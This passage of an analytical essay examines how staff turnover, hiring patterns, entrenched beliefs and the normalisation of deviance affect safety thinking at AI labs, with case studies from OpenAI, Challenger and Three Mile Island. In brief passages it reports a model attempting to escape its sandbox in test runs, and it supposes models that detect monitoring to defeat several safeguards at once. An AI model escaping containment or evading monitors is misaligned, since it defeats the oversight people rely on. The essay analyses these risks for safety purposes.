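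New ideas also have to reach the people who write the rules. In March's model, anyone whose beliefs are more accurate than the organisation's code can influence it immediately. Rodan tried choosing the influential group by length of service instead. In a stable world, using seniority for some of the choices did little harm, because people who had stayed longer usually knew more. When seniority was the only criterion, the organisation could not learn at all. A lab that hires an unusual expert but lets only its veterans write safety rules would gain little from her ideas, even if they were good.

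Experimentation by existing staff can also bring variety to an organisation's beliefs. Walker (2018), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, simulated an organisation whose members learn both from a code and from each other. In exploratory runs, a small amount of random experimentation by individuals was preferable to turnover as a source of new beliefs. Rodan also found that moderate free experimentation helped. For a lab, this suggests that letting staff spend time on an unpopular hypothesis might bring in new ideas without losing experienced people. However, the only harm from a failed experiment in these simulations is the loss of a correct belief, and experiments with a dangerous model could do more harm than that.

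### Beliefs that outlast the people who held them

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group would keep a false belief after everyone who introduced it had left. They used an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judged it alone said, on average, that it moved a little under 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell placed newcomers in small groups with confederates, who were told to say it moved about 15 or 16 inches. After each round of 30 judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, until no confederates remained.

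The exaggerated estimates lasted for four or five rounds after the last confederate had left. People in those later rounds had no reason to exaggerate, and some had never met a confederate but had learned from others who had. But the estimates fell gradually, and the groups eventually gave much the same answers as people who judged alone.

The estimates probably fell because every newcomer could see the light and gave an answer slightly closer to what she saw. New staff at a lab can't check most beliefs about catastrophic risk against their own observations, so a mistaken belief could persist through many more generations of staff.

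In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the same illusion to study why some beliefs pass on more reliably than others. She kept the task the same but varied what participants were told about the setting. Some thought they were simply working beside another person. Others thought they both belonged to an organisation, and a third group thought the more experienced person held the office of Light Operator in it. The more institutional the setting seemed, the more faithfully participants passed on the estimates they had heard, and the more they resisted later attempts to change those estimates.

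Zucker's participants had no stake in the answer, and a title invented for an experiment carries much less authority than a real chain of command. Still, her results suggest that a lab's recruits may accept a belief about risk more readily when it comes from a head of safety, or as an official position, than when a colleague mentions it as her own view. That would help a lab keep a precaution after the people who devised it had left, whether or not the precaution was sound.

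### Who joins and who leaves

Employees do not leave at random, unlike the members in March's model and the participants in Jacobs and Campbell's groups. In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. As Walker summarises the theory, people want to join groups that share their goals, groups tend to choose such people, and dissenters who get in anyway are more likely to leave. This can happen without anyone intending it. Schneider argued that the resulting uniformity can stop an organisation from noticing changes around it, or from adapting when it does notice.

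Hiring and departures can remove a belief from a lab even if nobody there changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 safety staff think its tests are inadequate. Each year 30% of these doubters leave, compared with 10% of their colleagues, and one in ten of the replacements shares their doubts. After a year the lab has about 15 doubters, and the number eventually settles below four. In the first year the lab would keep 86% of its safety staff, which would look healthy to anyone who saw only the overall rate.

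Employees can also leave because of a change the lab has already made. In a 2001 study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton found that companies lost more staff when leaders changed the founders' employment model, meaning the founders' ideas about how to choose employees, coordinate their work and keep them attached to the company. The turnover harmed the companies' later performance. The extra departures seemed to come mainly from the longest-serving employees, which the researchers attributed to disenchantment.

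Baron, Hannan and Burton studied employment, not beliefs about safety, but a similar process is plausible at an AI lab. People who joined because of the lab's founding beliefs have the most reason to leave when its leaders abandon those beliefs. A wave of safety resignations may then be mainly a result of the lab's change in beliefs, though it may also help the new beliefs persist.

### Headcount, tenure and retention

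Outsiders do not have the labs' personnel records, so they rely on press reports and on companies that track people's careers. One of these, the venture capital firm SignalFire, says its software follows more than 650 million professionals. Its talent report (SignalFire, 2025) ranked Anthropic first in retention among the large AI companies. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, so they exclude everyone who joined in the rapid growth since.

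A second set of figures, from a company called Zeki, compares hires with departures among researchers and advanced engineers. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The annual departure rates in this table are estimates that assume people left at a steady rate over the two years.

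| Company | Still there after two years | Departures per year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | about 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | about 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | about 20% | 3 (2025) |

Comparing these rates with Rodan's best rate of 1% per period can't show whether either company has too much turnover, because a period in the model has no fixed length. If a period lasts a month, Anthropic loses about 0.9% of its staff per period and OpenAI about 1.7%, both close to the best rate. If it lasts three months, the figures are about 2.8% and 4.9%, both well above the best rate.

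The hiring ratios measure growth more than turnover. At 22 hires per departure, only one hire in 22 replaces somebody, and the rest make the company larger. Tetley (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. If it did and nobody left, about 44% of its staff at the end of the year would have joined since March. If people left at the earlier rate, the share would be about half.

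The organisation in March's model stays the same size, so his results do not cover growth. Growth brings in new beliefs without removing the people who hold the old ones, so a lab should lose less knowledge through growth than through turnover. But growth also changes who teaches the newcomers. Jacobs and Campbell replaced one person at a time, and each newcomer sat with people who already knew the group's norm. In a lab that nearly doubles within a year, many recruits will learn the job from people who arrived only a few months earlier. The founders' assumptions might weaken as a result, or the lab might rely more on written rules, which are easier to teach to many people than the reasons behind them.

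Anthropic may be an example of such dilution. The newsletter thezvi credits the company with considerable effort on its safety culture but claims that much of the staff doesn't share it. The claim is based on the writer's conversations with employees, who may not be typical, and it doesn't show that the newer staff are the ones who differ.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and, in October 2026, published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-tenured employees. Growth, rather than departures, explains much of this. OpenAI had fewer than a thousand employees when he joined in 2023. Even if none of them had ever left, he would have been in the longest-serving quarter of its staff by March 2026.

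Short tenure still matters, whatever its cause, because few people at such a company can remember why it adopted a particular rule, or how dangerous its leaders once thought a model much weaker than the current one was. Before he left OpenAI, Robinson led the drafting of its current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. His successors still have the documents, but they can't ask him which thresholds he was confident about and which were compromises.

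### Where recruits come from

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. This is one man's recollection of a company with thousands of employees, and some people with that experience may have worked there without his knowing. But he worked on safety for most of the company's major launches, so any who did probably had little influence on its safety reports.

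Other evidence suggests that the labs recruit from a narrow range of employers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, found that Anthropic hires most often from Google, followed by Meta, Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's top two sources are also Google and Meta, and its others include Apple, Stripe and Microsoft. Google DeepMind's largest source is internal transfers, followed by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These rankings don't include the number of hires from each employer, and an engineer from Google may hold any view about catastrophic risk.

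In March's terms, many of these recruits are probably close to the code on some questions and far from it on others. Someone who has worked only on consumer software may assume that a company can release a product and fix its faults later. A hundred recruits who share that assumption add little variety on that question, even if they disagree about everything else. If the assumption is wrong, hiring them resembles the case Chanda and colleagues simulated, in which most members begin with the same mistakes.

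An engineer from a nuclear plant would bring different assumptions, such as that a system needs several independent barriers and proof that each one works. She would know little about AI at first, so in March's model the code could not learn from her straight away. An actual lab could ask for her advice at once on the subjects she already understands. But it would have to judge her by her record in another industry, and her colleagues may not accept that experience with reactors applies to AI models.

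Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with the central point, that AI safety had not sufficiently adopted safety engineering practices from other fields. In a reply that thezvi also quotes, he called this "substantial and correct" and added that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough for current models.

### The departures from OpenAI

OpenAI has lost safety-minded staff in several waves. In the earliest, Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded a rival lab, Anthropic, with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues.

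In March's model, the beliefs of people who leave disappear from the simulation, but the people who left OpenAI wrote the founding rules of another lab, Anthropic. Views that had been one side of an argument at OpenAI became the starting point at Anthropic, and new staff learned them as the company's position. The founders also brought the beliefs they shared with the colleagues they left behind, including the expectation that larger models would keep getting more capable. A breakaway lab may therefore differ from its parent on the question that caused the split but keep most of the parent's other assumptions, right or wrong.

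Another wave of departures came in 2024. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May. He complained that the company had put products ahead of its safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved his Superalignment team, which was preparing for AI systems more capable than people.

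Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly thirty people who had worked on AGI safety at the company had left by August 2024. He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI's risks. His estimate of their motives is weaker evidence than his count, because he could not speak for everyone who had resigned and had left over his own concerns.

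In October, Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage was leaving. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led, which worked on policies to prepare the company and society for artificial general intelligence. Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, left soon afterwards. In her farewell message, quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". She said that, with Brundage and his team gone, she could pursue her goals more effectively outside the company.

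Campbell's account shows how one departure can lead to another. Barry Staw, a management scholar whose 1980 analysis Walker summarises, listed demoralisation among the harmful effects of turnover, because people who stay may read a colleague's exit as a sign of wider problems. He also listed benefits, including the end of entrenched conflicts. But ending a conflict can harm safety. Meetings may go more smoothly after a persistent critic leaves because nobody raises her objection any more.

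Departures continued after 2024. Gizmodo reports that Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, and that the Mission Alignment team ended in February 2026. That month, senior staff also left xAI and Anthropic, some in protest, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left before Robinson, and that the company dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

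Closing a team can matter more than losing its leader. A new head of safety inherits a budget, a staff and a reason to ask the same questions as their predecessor, but if the lab closes the team, those questions may no longer be anybody's job. Outsiders can mistake a reorganisation for a closure, though. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other groups. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

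### Do safety departures entrench a lab's view?

The argument that they do follows from Jo's simplified model, in which one dissenter is right and the code and everyone else are wrong. Suppose that in each period in which the code fails to learn from her, she leaves with probability *ℓ*, and someone who accepts the code replaces her. If *p* is again the socialisation rate and *q* the code learning rate, the chance that the truth wins becomes:

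*W* = *q* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *ℓ*)]

When the code learns at a rate of 0.2 and socialisation is slow, at 0.1, a 10% chance of leaving each period reduces *W* from 71% to 57%. When socialisation is fast, at 0.9, *W* is about 22% with or without departures, because the dissenter would usually have given in before she left. Departures therefore do the most damage at labs where dissenters could otherwise have held out.

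A lab gains from replacing a dissenter if the recruit is more likely to see the error than the dissenter was to resist for one more period. The recruit's chance of seeing it must exceed 10% when socialisation is fast and 90% when it is slow. This is March's result for a single fact. It suggests that judging the loss of Leike or Brundage requires knowing who took over their work and how freely those people could disagree.

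One objection to the entrenchment argument is that people who leave a lab keep their beliefs. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and others have made the same move. Fortune (2025), reporting SignalFire's data, said that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire considered part of this imbalance unsurprising, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving staff to draw on. The figures cover engineers in general, so they don't show how many moved because of safety.

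Some people who left labs have also gone into government or taken their views to the public. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, became head of AI safety at the United States AI Safety Institute in 2024. Kokotajlo later published forecasts of AI progress that reached a much wider audience than an internal memo could have.

Some knowledge is lost when researchers change labs. Glance, Hogg and Huberman's *Training and Turnover in Organizations* models an industry in which trained workers can move between firms. Workers who move keep only a fraction *r* of the extra productivity they gained from training. The model concerns output, not beliefs, but safety knowledge also transfers only in part. A researcher can take a general method for testing models to a new employer, but her knowledge of how her old lab's monitoring fails is useful mainly at that lab. A confidentiality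 agreement may also prevent her from telling anyone else.

People who leave a lab can spread a belief through the industry, but the lab they left may still not adopt it. If people who doubt their lab's safeguards keep moving to the same competitor, beliefs within each lab become more uniform and the differences between labs grow. Some people in the industry still know about a given error, but fewer of them work at the lab making it.

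People who leave a lab can still influence it from outside, by helping a regulator write a testing rule or persuading customers to ask for one. This may change the lab's conduct, perhaps more than an internal memo would have. But if its staff run the new tests only because the law requires them, the lab's beliefs have not changed.

The public record only partly supports the entrenchment argument. OpenAI lost many of the people most worried about its assumptions, and two of them described conditions that made others less willing to speak or stay. But the worry remained at the company after they left. Robinson resigned more than two years after Leike, and Achiam, who worked with him, said that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. If so, Robinson formed his view through the work itself, at a company that had already lost many of its earlier critics. Achiam himself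 agreed with the core of the criticism, which shows that some people who stayed also had doubts. To find out whether the departures made such doubts rarer, a researcher would need to know what OpenAI's staff believed before and after each wave, and nobody outside the company has published a survey of this.

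## Why an assumption can outlast the evidence against it

A lab can keep a mistaken safety assumption even if the people who doubt it stay and the evidence supports them. Evidence usually contradicts several beliefs taken together rather than a single belief, so people have to decide which one to give up, and they may choose the wrong one. Entrenchment is the degree to which a lab would keep an assumption when it faces such a choice.

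### Which beliefs people give up first

In *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (1988), Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson ranked a person's beliefs by how ready she would be to give them up. In their theory, when new information conflicts with what she believes, she gives up the less entrenched beliefs and keeps the more entrenched ones.

Suppose a lab believes that its tests reveal any dangerous skill if staff run them properly, and that staff ran them properly on a new model. The model scores low and the lab releases it, but users soon find that it has a dangerous skill. At least one of the lab's two beliefs must be false. The lab will give up the one it is less attached to, concluding either that the tests are inadequate or that the testers made a mistake. Both conclusions fit the evidence, so a lab that blames the testers every time can go on trusting its tests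 indefinitely.

Write A ≤ B if B is at least as entrenched as A. Gärdenfors and Makinson's ranking has to meet these conditions:

- If A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C.
- If A logically implies B, then A ≤ B, because nobody can consistently give up B and keep A.
- Either A ≤ (A and B) or B ≤ (A and B), because anyone who gives up a joint claim has to give up at least one of its parts.
- Statements that a consistent person doesn't believe rank below everything she does believe.
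- Only logical truths rank at the very top.

Under the second and third conditions, a joint claim is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. However, a joint claim can be less probable than either part. If two independent beliefs are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that both are true is 81%. An entrenchment ranking can therefore differ from a probability ranking, and an organisation can hold one belief more firmly than another that has better support.

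These conditions do not determine the order of most beliefs. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, proposed a reason some things are harder to change than others, which he called generative entrenchment. The more an organism's later development depends on a feature, the more damage changing it is likely to do, so evolution tends to preserve it. Wimsatt applied the same idea to scientific theories and technology.

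At a lab, release schedules, customer contracts and the thresholds in the safety framework may all depend on the belief that the tests work. If staff admit that they ran a test badly, they lose a week repeating it, but if they admit that the tests don't work, they may have to reconsider every model they have released. This gives them a reason to blame the testers whether or not the testers made a mistake.

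### Confidence, entrenchment and deceit

Someone who refuses to give up a belief may have good reason to hold it. A lab might trust its tests because outside researchers hid dangerous skills in several models and the tests found them all. Its confidence follows the evidence if it would have lost trust in the tests had they missed those skills. If it would have explained the failure away, the belief is more entrenched than the evidence justifies, though it may still be true. Entrenchment also differs from deceit, in which leaders change their private beliefs in response to the evidence but not their public statements.

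Staff can fail this test without noticing. Suppose they would take a good result as proof that a model is safe and a bad result as proof that the lab catches problems in time. Neither result then gives them a reason to think their precautions are adequate, because they would have thought so either way.

To check whether evidence could change an assumption, a lab can ask staff to write down, before a test, which results would make them abandon it. Observers can also compare how the lab treats good and bad results, such as whether it repeats only the tests that a model fails. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, and the lab repeats a failed test up to twice, the model will eventually pass 49% of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

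Entrenchment and deceit need different remedies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sincere error with the "amoral calculator" model of disasters, in which managers knowingly weigh the costs and benefits of breaking safety norms. Penalties and whistleblowers can deter a calculating manager but have much less effect on one who sincerely believes the product is safe.

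### The competency trap

An organisation can also get stuck with an inferior method even when it interprets its results correctly. Barbara Levitt and James March described this as a competency trap in *Organizational Learning* (1988). An organisation that does well with an inferior method keeps using it and gets better at it, so it never gets enough practice with a superior method to make switching worthwhile.

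Suppose a lab's usual adversarial testing finds 60% of the serious flaws in a model. A form of hazard analysis from another industry would find only 40% at first, but 80% once staff had a year's practice. Whenever the lab compares the two, the familiar method finds more flaws, so staff keep using it and get even better at it. To discover that the other method was superior, the lab would have to accept worse results for months, which is especially hard to justify in safety work.

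A lab that is good at repairing models after release may be in this position. Repair will look more effective than prevention partly because its staff have practised it so much. Robinson's recollection that he never met a colleague from aviation or nuclear power fits this explanation, though a lab might also avoid those fields' methods because it has good reason to think they don't suit AI.

Levitt and March also described superstitious learning, in which people draw confident lessons from experience even though their actions had little to do with the outcome. If a lab tests a model thoroughly, releases it and sees no disaster, its staff may credit the testing, even though the model might have been harmless anyway.

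### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a lab doesn't know whether each launch has a 1 in 50 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and considers the two equally likely. After *n* launches without a disaster, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the higher risk as:

0.98^*n* / (0.98^*n* + 0.999^*n*)

After 20 clean launches, this probability is about 41%. The record has barely changed the odds because a lab facing a 1 in 50 risk per launch would still have a 67% chance of getting through all 20.

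| Clean launches | Probability that the risk is 1 in 50 | Average risk of the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 95 |
| 20 | 41% | 1 in 115 |
| 50 | 28% | 1 in 160 |
| 100 | 13% | 1 in 290 |
| 200 | 2% | 1 in 710 |

The probability of the higher risk falls below 5% only after 154 clean launches. Robinson worked on 12 launches at OpenAI, and at that pace 154 would take about 45 years.

This calculation is also too favorable to the lab, because it treats every launch as the same when each new frontier model is more capable than the last. If the first model has a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a disaster and the risk doubles with each new model, the lab has a 77% chance of completing eight launches without one. The ninth launch has a risk of about 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a lab can have a long clean record while its risk grows.

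There is reason to expect an earlier model's safety record to transfer poorly to a new one. The earlier model may have been harmless because it couldn't carry out a dangerous plan, in which case the safeguards are first really tested when a later model can. A more capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, or find ways around a restriction that its predecessor never looked for. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on a subsystem's record in a different aircraft. Barkett and colleagues recommend that labs treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and gather separate evidence of safety for each new generation.

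Earlier models can still be informative. If progress is as continuous as Google DeepMind's researchers assume, the next model should resemble the last in many ways, so a flaw found in the last model is a good reason to look for it in the next. Finding no flaws in the last model is much weaker evidence that the next has none.

### Near misses

A clean record can include events that almost became disasters. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people interpret such events. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions. They rated him much more favourably when the mission succeeded by luck than when it failed, although his decisions were the same.

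In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. The earlier storms gave them no useful information about the danger, because the experimenters had already told them the probability of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss can make a risk feel smaller even when people's estimate of its probability doesn't change.

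Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, suggests that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People became more willing to take risks when they heard about it as a disaster that didn't happen, but more cautious when the description emphasized how close the disaster had come.

How staff classify a near miss can greatly affect their estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, a lab with 20 clean launches had a 41% chance that its risk was 1 in 50. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as disasters, whichever risk is correct, and nobody looked for them during those launches. If launch 21 is a near miss, the probability of the higher risk should rise to 93%. If staff record it as another success, they will put the probability at 40%, slightly lower than before.

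According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Staff might take a failed attempt as evidence that the sandbox works, or that the model is trying to get out. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a lab that draws only the first will become more confident in the sandbox with each failed attempt.

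### Information lost between departments

Sometimes the evidence never reaches the people who make the decision. Kroll and colleagues point out that some teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger that later destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the disaster, called this problem structural secrecy. People in one department don't see everything another department knows, and the reports they exchange leave out detail, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

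The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is another example. Operators had become used to handling minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. Barkett and colleagues argue that this was reasonable day to day, because no plant could treat every anomaly as a crisis. But what operators did moved further and further from the written procedures. When a relief valve stuck open, confusing instrument readings led them to misunderstand the state of the reactor.

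Dividing up a risk calculation can also hide a danger. Kroll and colleagues describe how analysts often multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. Suppose three teams at a lab each build a safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together in one case in a million. But if a single skill, such as recognising when monitoring is switched on, lets a model defeat all three in one case in a thousand, the true risk is about a thousand times higher. Each team may have described its own safeguard accurately, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the three shared a weakness.

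Evaluators at a lab might know that a test covered only short tasks, while the executives who approve the model's release see only that it passed. The executives would then keep trusting the test despite evidence that their own staff had collected.

### The Challenger O-rings

Vaughan combined several of these mechanisms in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she introduced the term "normalisation of deviance". It describes how people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster follows.

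Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the space shuttle's booster rockets in sections and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They analysed the damage and decided that the erosion would stay within limits, and that the second ring would seal the joint if the first failed. NASA accepted the risk and kept flying the shuttle.

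Vaughan found that NASA repeatedly went through the same sequence. Engineers noticed and officially acknowledged a sign of danger, they reviewed the evidence, managers accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew. Each safe return then became part of the evidence for accepting somewhat worse damage. By 1985, engineers had found soot beyond the first O-ring after a cold launch, and on another flight the first O-ring had failed completely and the second was damaged. In Gärdenfors and Makinson's terms, NASA had kept the belief that the booster joint was safe and given up the belief that a safe joint shows no damage.

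On the night of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They recommended waiting until the joint was at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers disputed the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage, which the engineers had not done in their presentation. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

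Vaughan emphasised that the people who approved the launch largely followed NASA's rules, which required engineers to support warnings with numbers. Barkett and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of the burden of proof. Originally, engineers had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe.

The shuttle's record could not have settled how risky flights were. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, heard estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Someone who at first thought those two figures equally likely to be right would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after all 24 successful flights.

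### The argument that AI labs are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same process may be under way in AI development. Their argument has five steps:

1. An organisation can drift towards disaster even if everyone in it acts in good faith.
2. Before the disasters involving Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, four mechanisms were at work: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the weakening of independent oversight.
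3. All four mechanisms now operate at frontier labs.
4. The labs are more vulnerable than NASA or Boeing were, because they are young, lack a mature safety standard and build systems that are harder to understand.
5. Labs may therefore be predisposed to drift towards failure, even if they complete every safety procedure.

Vaughan's work supports the first step well. For the second, Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalised deviance in every industry it covered (oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail). Their account of the 737 MAX shows how small changes can accumulate. Boeing first designed MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, for rare situations. It later gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification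 work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

However, Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so each one ended in disaster. They acknowledge that the cases can't show how often such drift leads to failure. Many organisations probably work under pressure, lose information between departments and never have a major accident.

The evidence for the third step is strongest on oversight, because labs write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied. On false assurance, Barkett and colleagues argue that when a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people treat this as validating both the model and the tests. That is plausible, but they don't quote a lab reasoning this way in a release decision.

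They also claim that at AI labs, as at NASA, people who want caution now bear the burden of proof. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier and concern AI races in general, so those three can't show how labs make release decisions today. As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite researchers who resigned because they thought their labs put products ahead of safety. Such resignations may show that leaders heard a warning and rejected it, which is a different problem from information getting lost.

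The fourth step raises a separate difficulty, because NASA's engineers departed from a standard they had set for themselves, whereas Barkett and colleagues say that in AI, industry practice becomes the standard. If there was no earlier standard to deviate from, the problem is weak standards. Normalisation of deviance fits better where a lab has published a precaution in its safety framework and then gradually tolerates exceptions.

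Barkett and colleagues accept that labs learning under difficult conditions would also have resignations and revise their safety policies. They propose that the direction of policy revisions could help distinguish learning from drift, but they haven't carried out that analysis, and they describe their contribution as conceptual.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI field is far more aware of its dangers than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a similar stage. Labs employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own systems might fail. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness isn't enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's engineers knew about O-ring erosion and wrote reports about it, which partly supports their argument. But today's labs can use the theory of normalised deviance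 to recognise warning signs, which NASA's engineers could not.

The argument's most serious limitation is that the full evidence for this kind of drift appears only after a disaster. Until then, a drifting lab may have the same record as one that is managing its risks well. Years without a catastrophe would therefore not count strongly against the argument, which makes it hard to refute. It is a good reason to examine a lab's assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are false.

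### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI was already doing this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from a small version in February to the full model in November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an interface it controlled, which let it monitor use and change the rules after release.

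Iterative deployment has a reasonable basis, because testers can't anticipate everything that millions of people will do with a model. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI also argued that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had since described the path to AGI as continuous, without a sudden leap. If that is right, each release should teach the company something about the next. Iterative deployment therefore depends on the same assumption of continuity as Google DeepMind's safety plan.

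In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Brundage objected that the company was tilting towards release unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that a lab repeats NASA's mistake if it moves to the next stage by default and needs proof of failure to stop. They say releasing in steps can be a real safeguard if the lab requires evidence of safety before each stage and the people who can halt a release are independent of those who want it.

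Robinson wrote in his resignation essay that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable.

A company that waits for problems to appear in use will certainly have some failures, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad they are. When a chatbot gives rude answers, its developers can find out quickly, correct it and apply the lesson to later models. This doesn't work if nobody detects the failure or if it can't be reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson's argument that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, yet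 labs have much less redundancy than nuclear plants.

The Indian Express headline *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* leaves out a condition in Robinson's sentence. As Asianet Newsable quotes it, the sentence begins "If this is the situation" and follows his argument that faster progress may leave companies unable to learn from their mistakes. He was saying that trial and error had become unsuitable for more dangerous systems, which is compatible with it having worked before.

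In a passage quoted by Mint, he also wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He connected this optimism with the company's history of success through extreme confidence. This resembles a competency trap. Each problem that staff fix after release gives them more practice and another reason to expect that they can fix the next one, but they learn little from it about problems they couldn't fix.

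Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. If it does so because of evidence of danger, that evidence limits its optimism at least somewhat.

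After the essay appeared, Brundage wrote, in posts that thezvi quotes, that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it might have made sense briefly in the GPT-3 era but no longer did once many deaths had been linked to AI. He then narrowed the criticism, writing that labs should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but shouldn't release products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. He regretted that the term had ended up "giving license to sloppiness".

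An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed. He called iterative deployment a massive success, and said that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people learned this through iterative deployment. He has a point, because developing models in secret would have exposed them to fewer users and critics. But by his reasoning, the method gets credit whether releases go well or badly, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the failures Robinson cites, also began during a test, so the lesson didn't come from releasing a product.

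The industries that Robinson admires offer a better defence of trial and error. Aviation and nuclear power learned many of their precautions from accidents, and Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". If those industries had to experience failures before they became safe, AI may have to as well. But AI labs can adopt many of the resulting practices without repeating the accidents, and no aircraft crash threatened irreversible harm to society as a whole.

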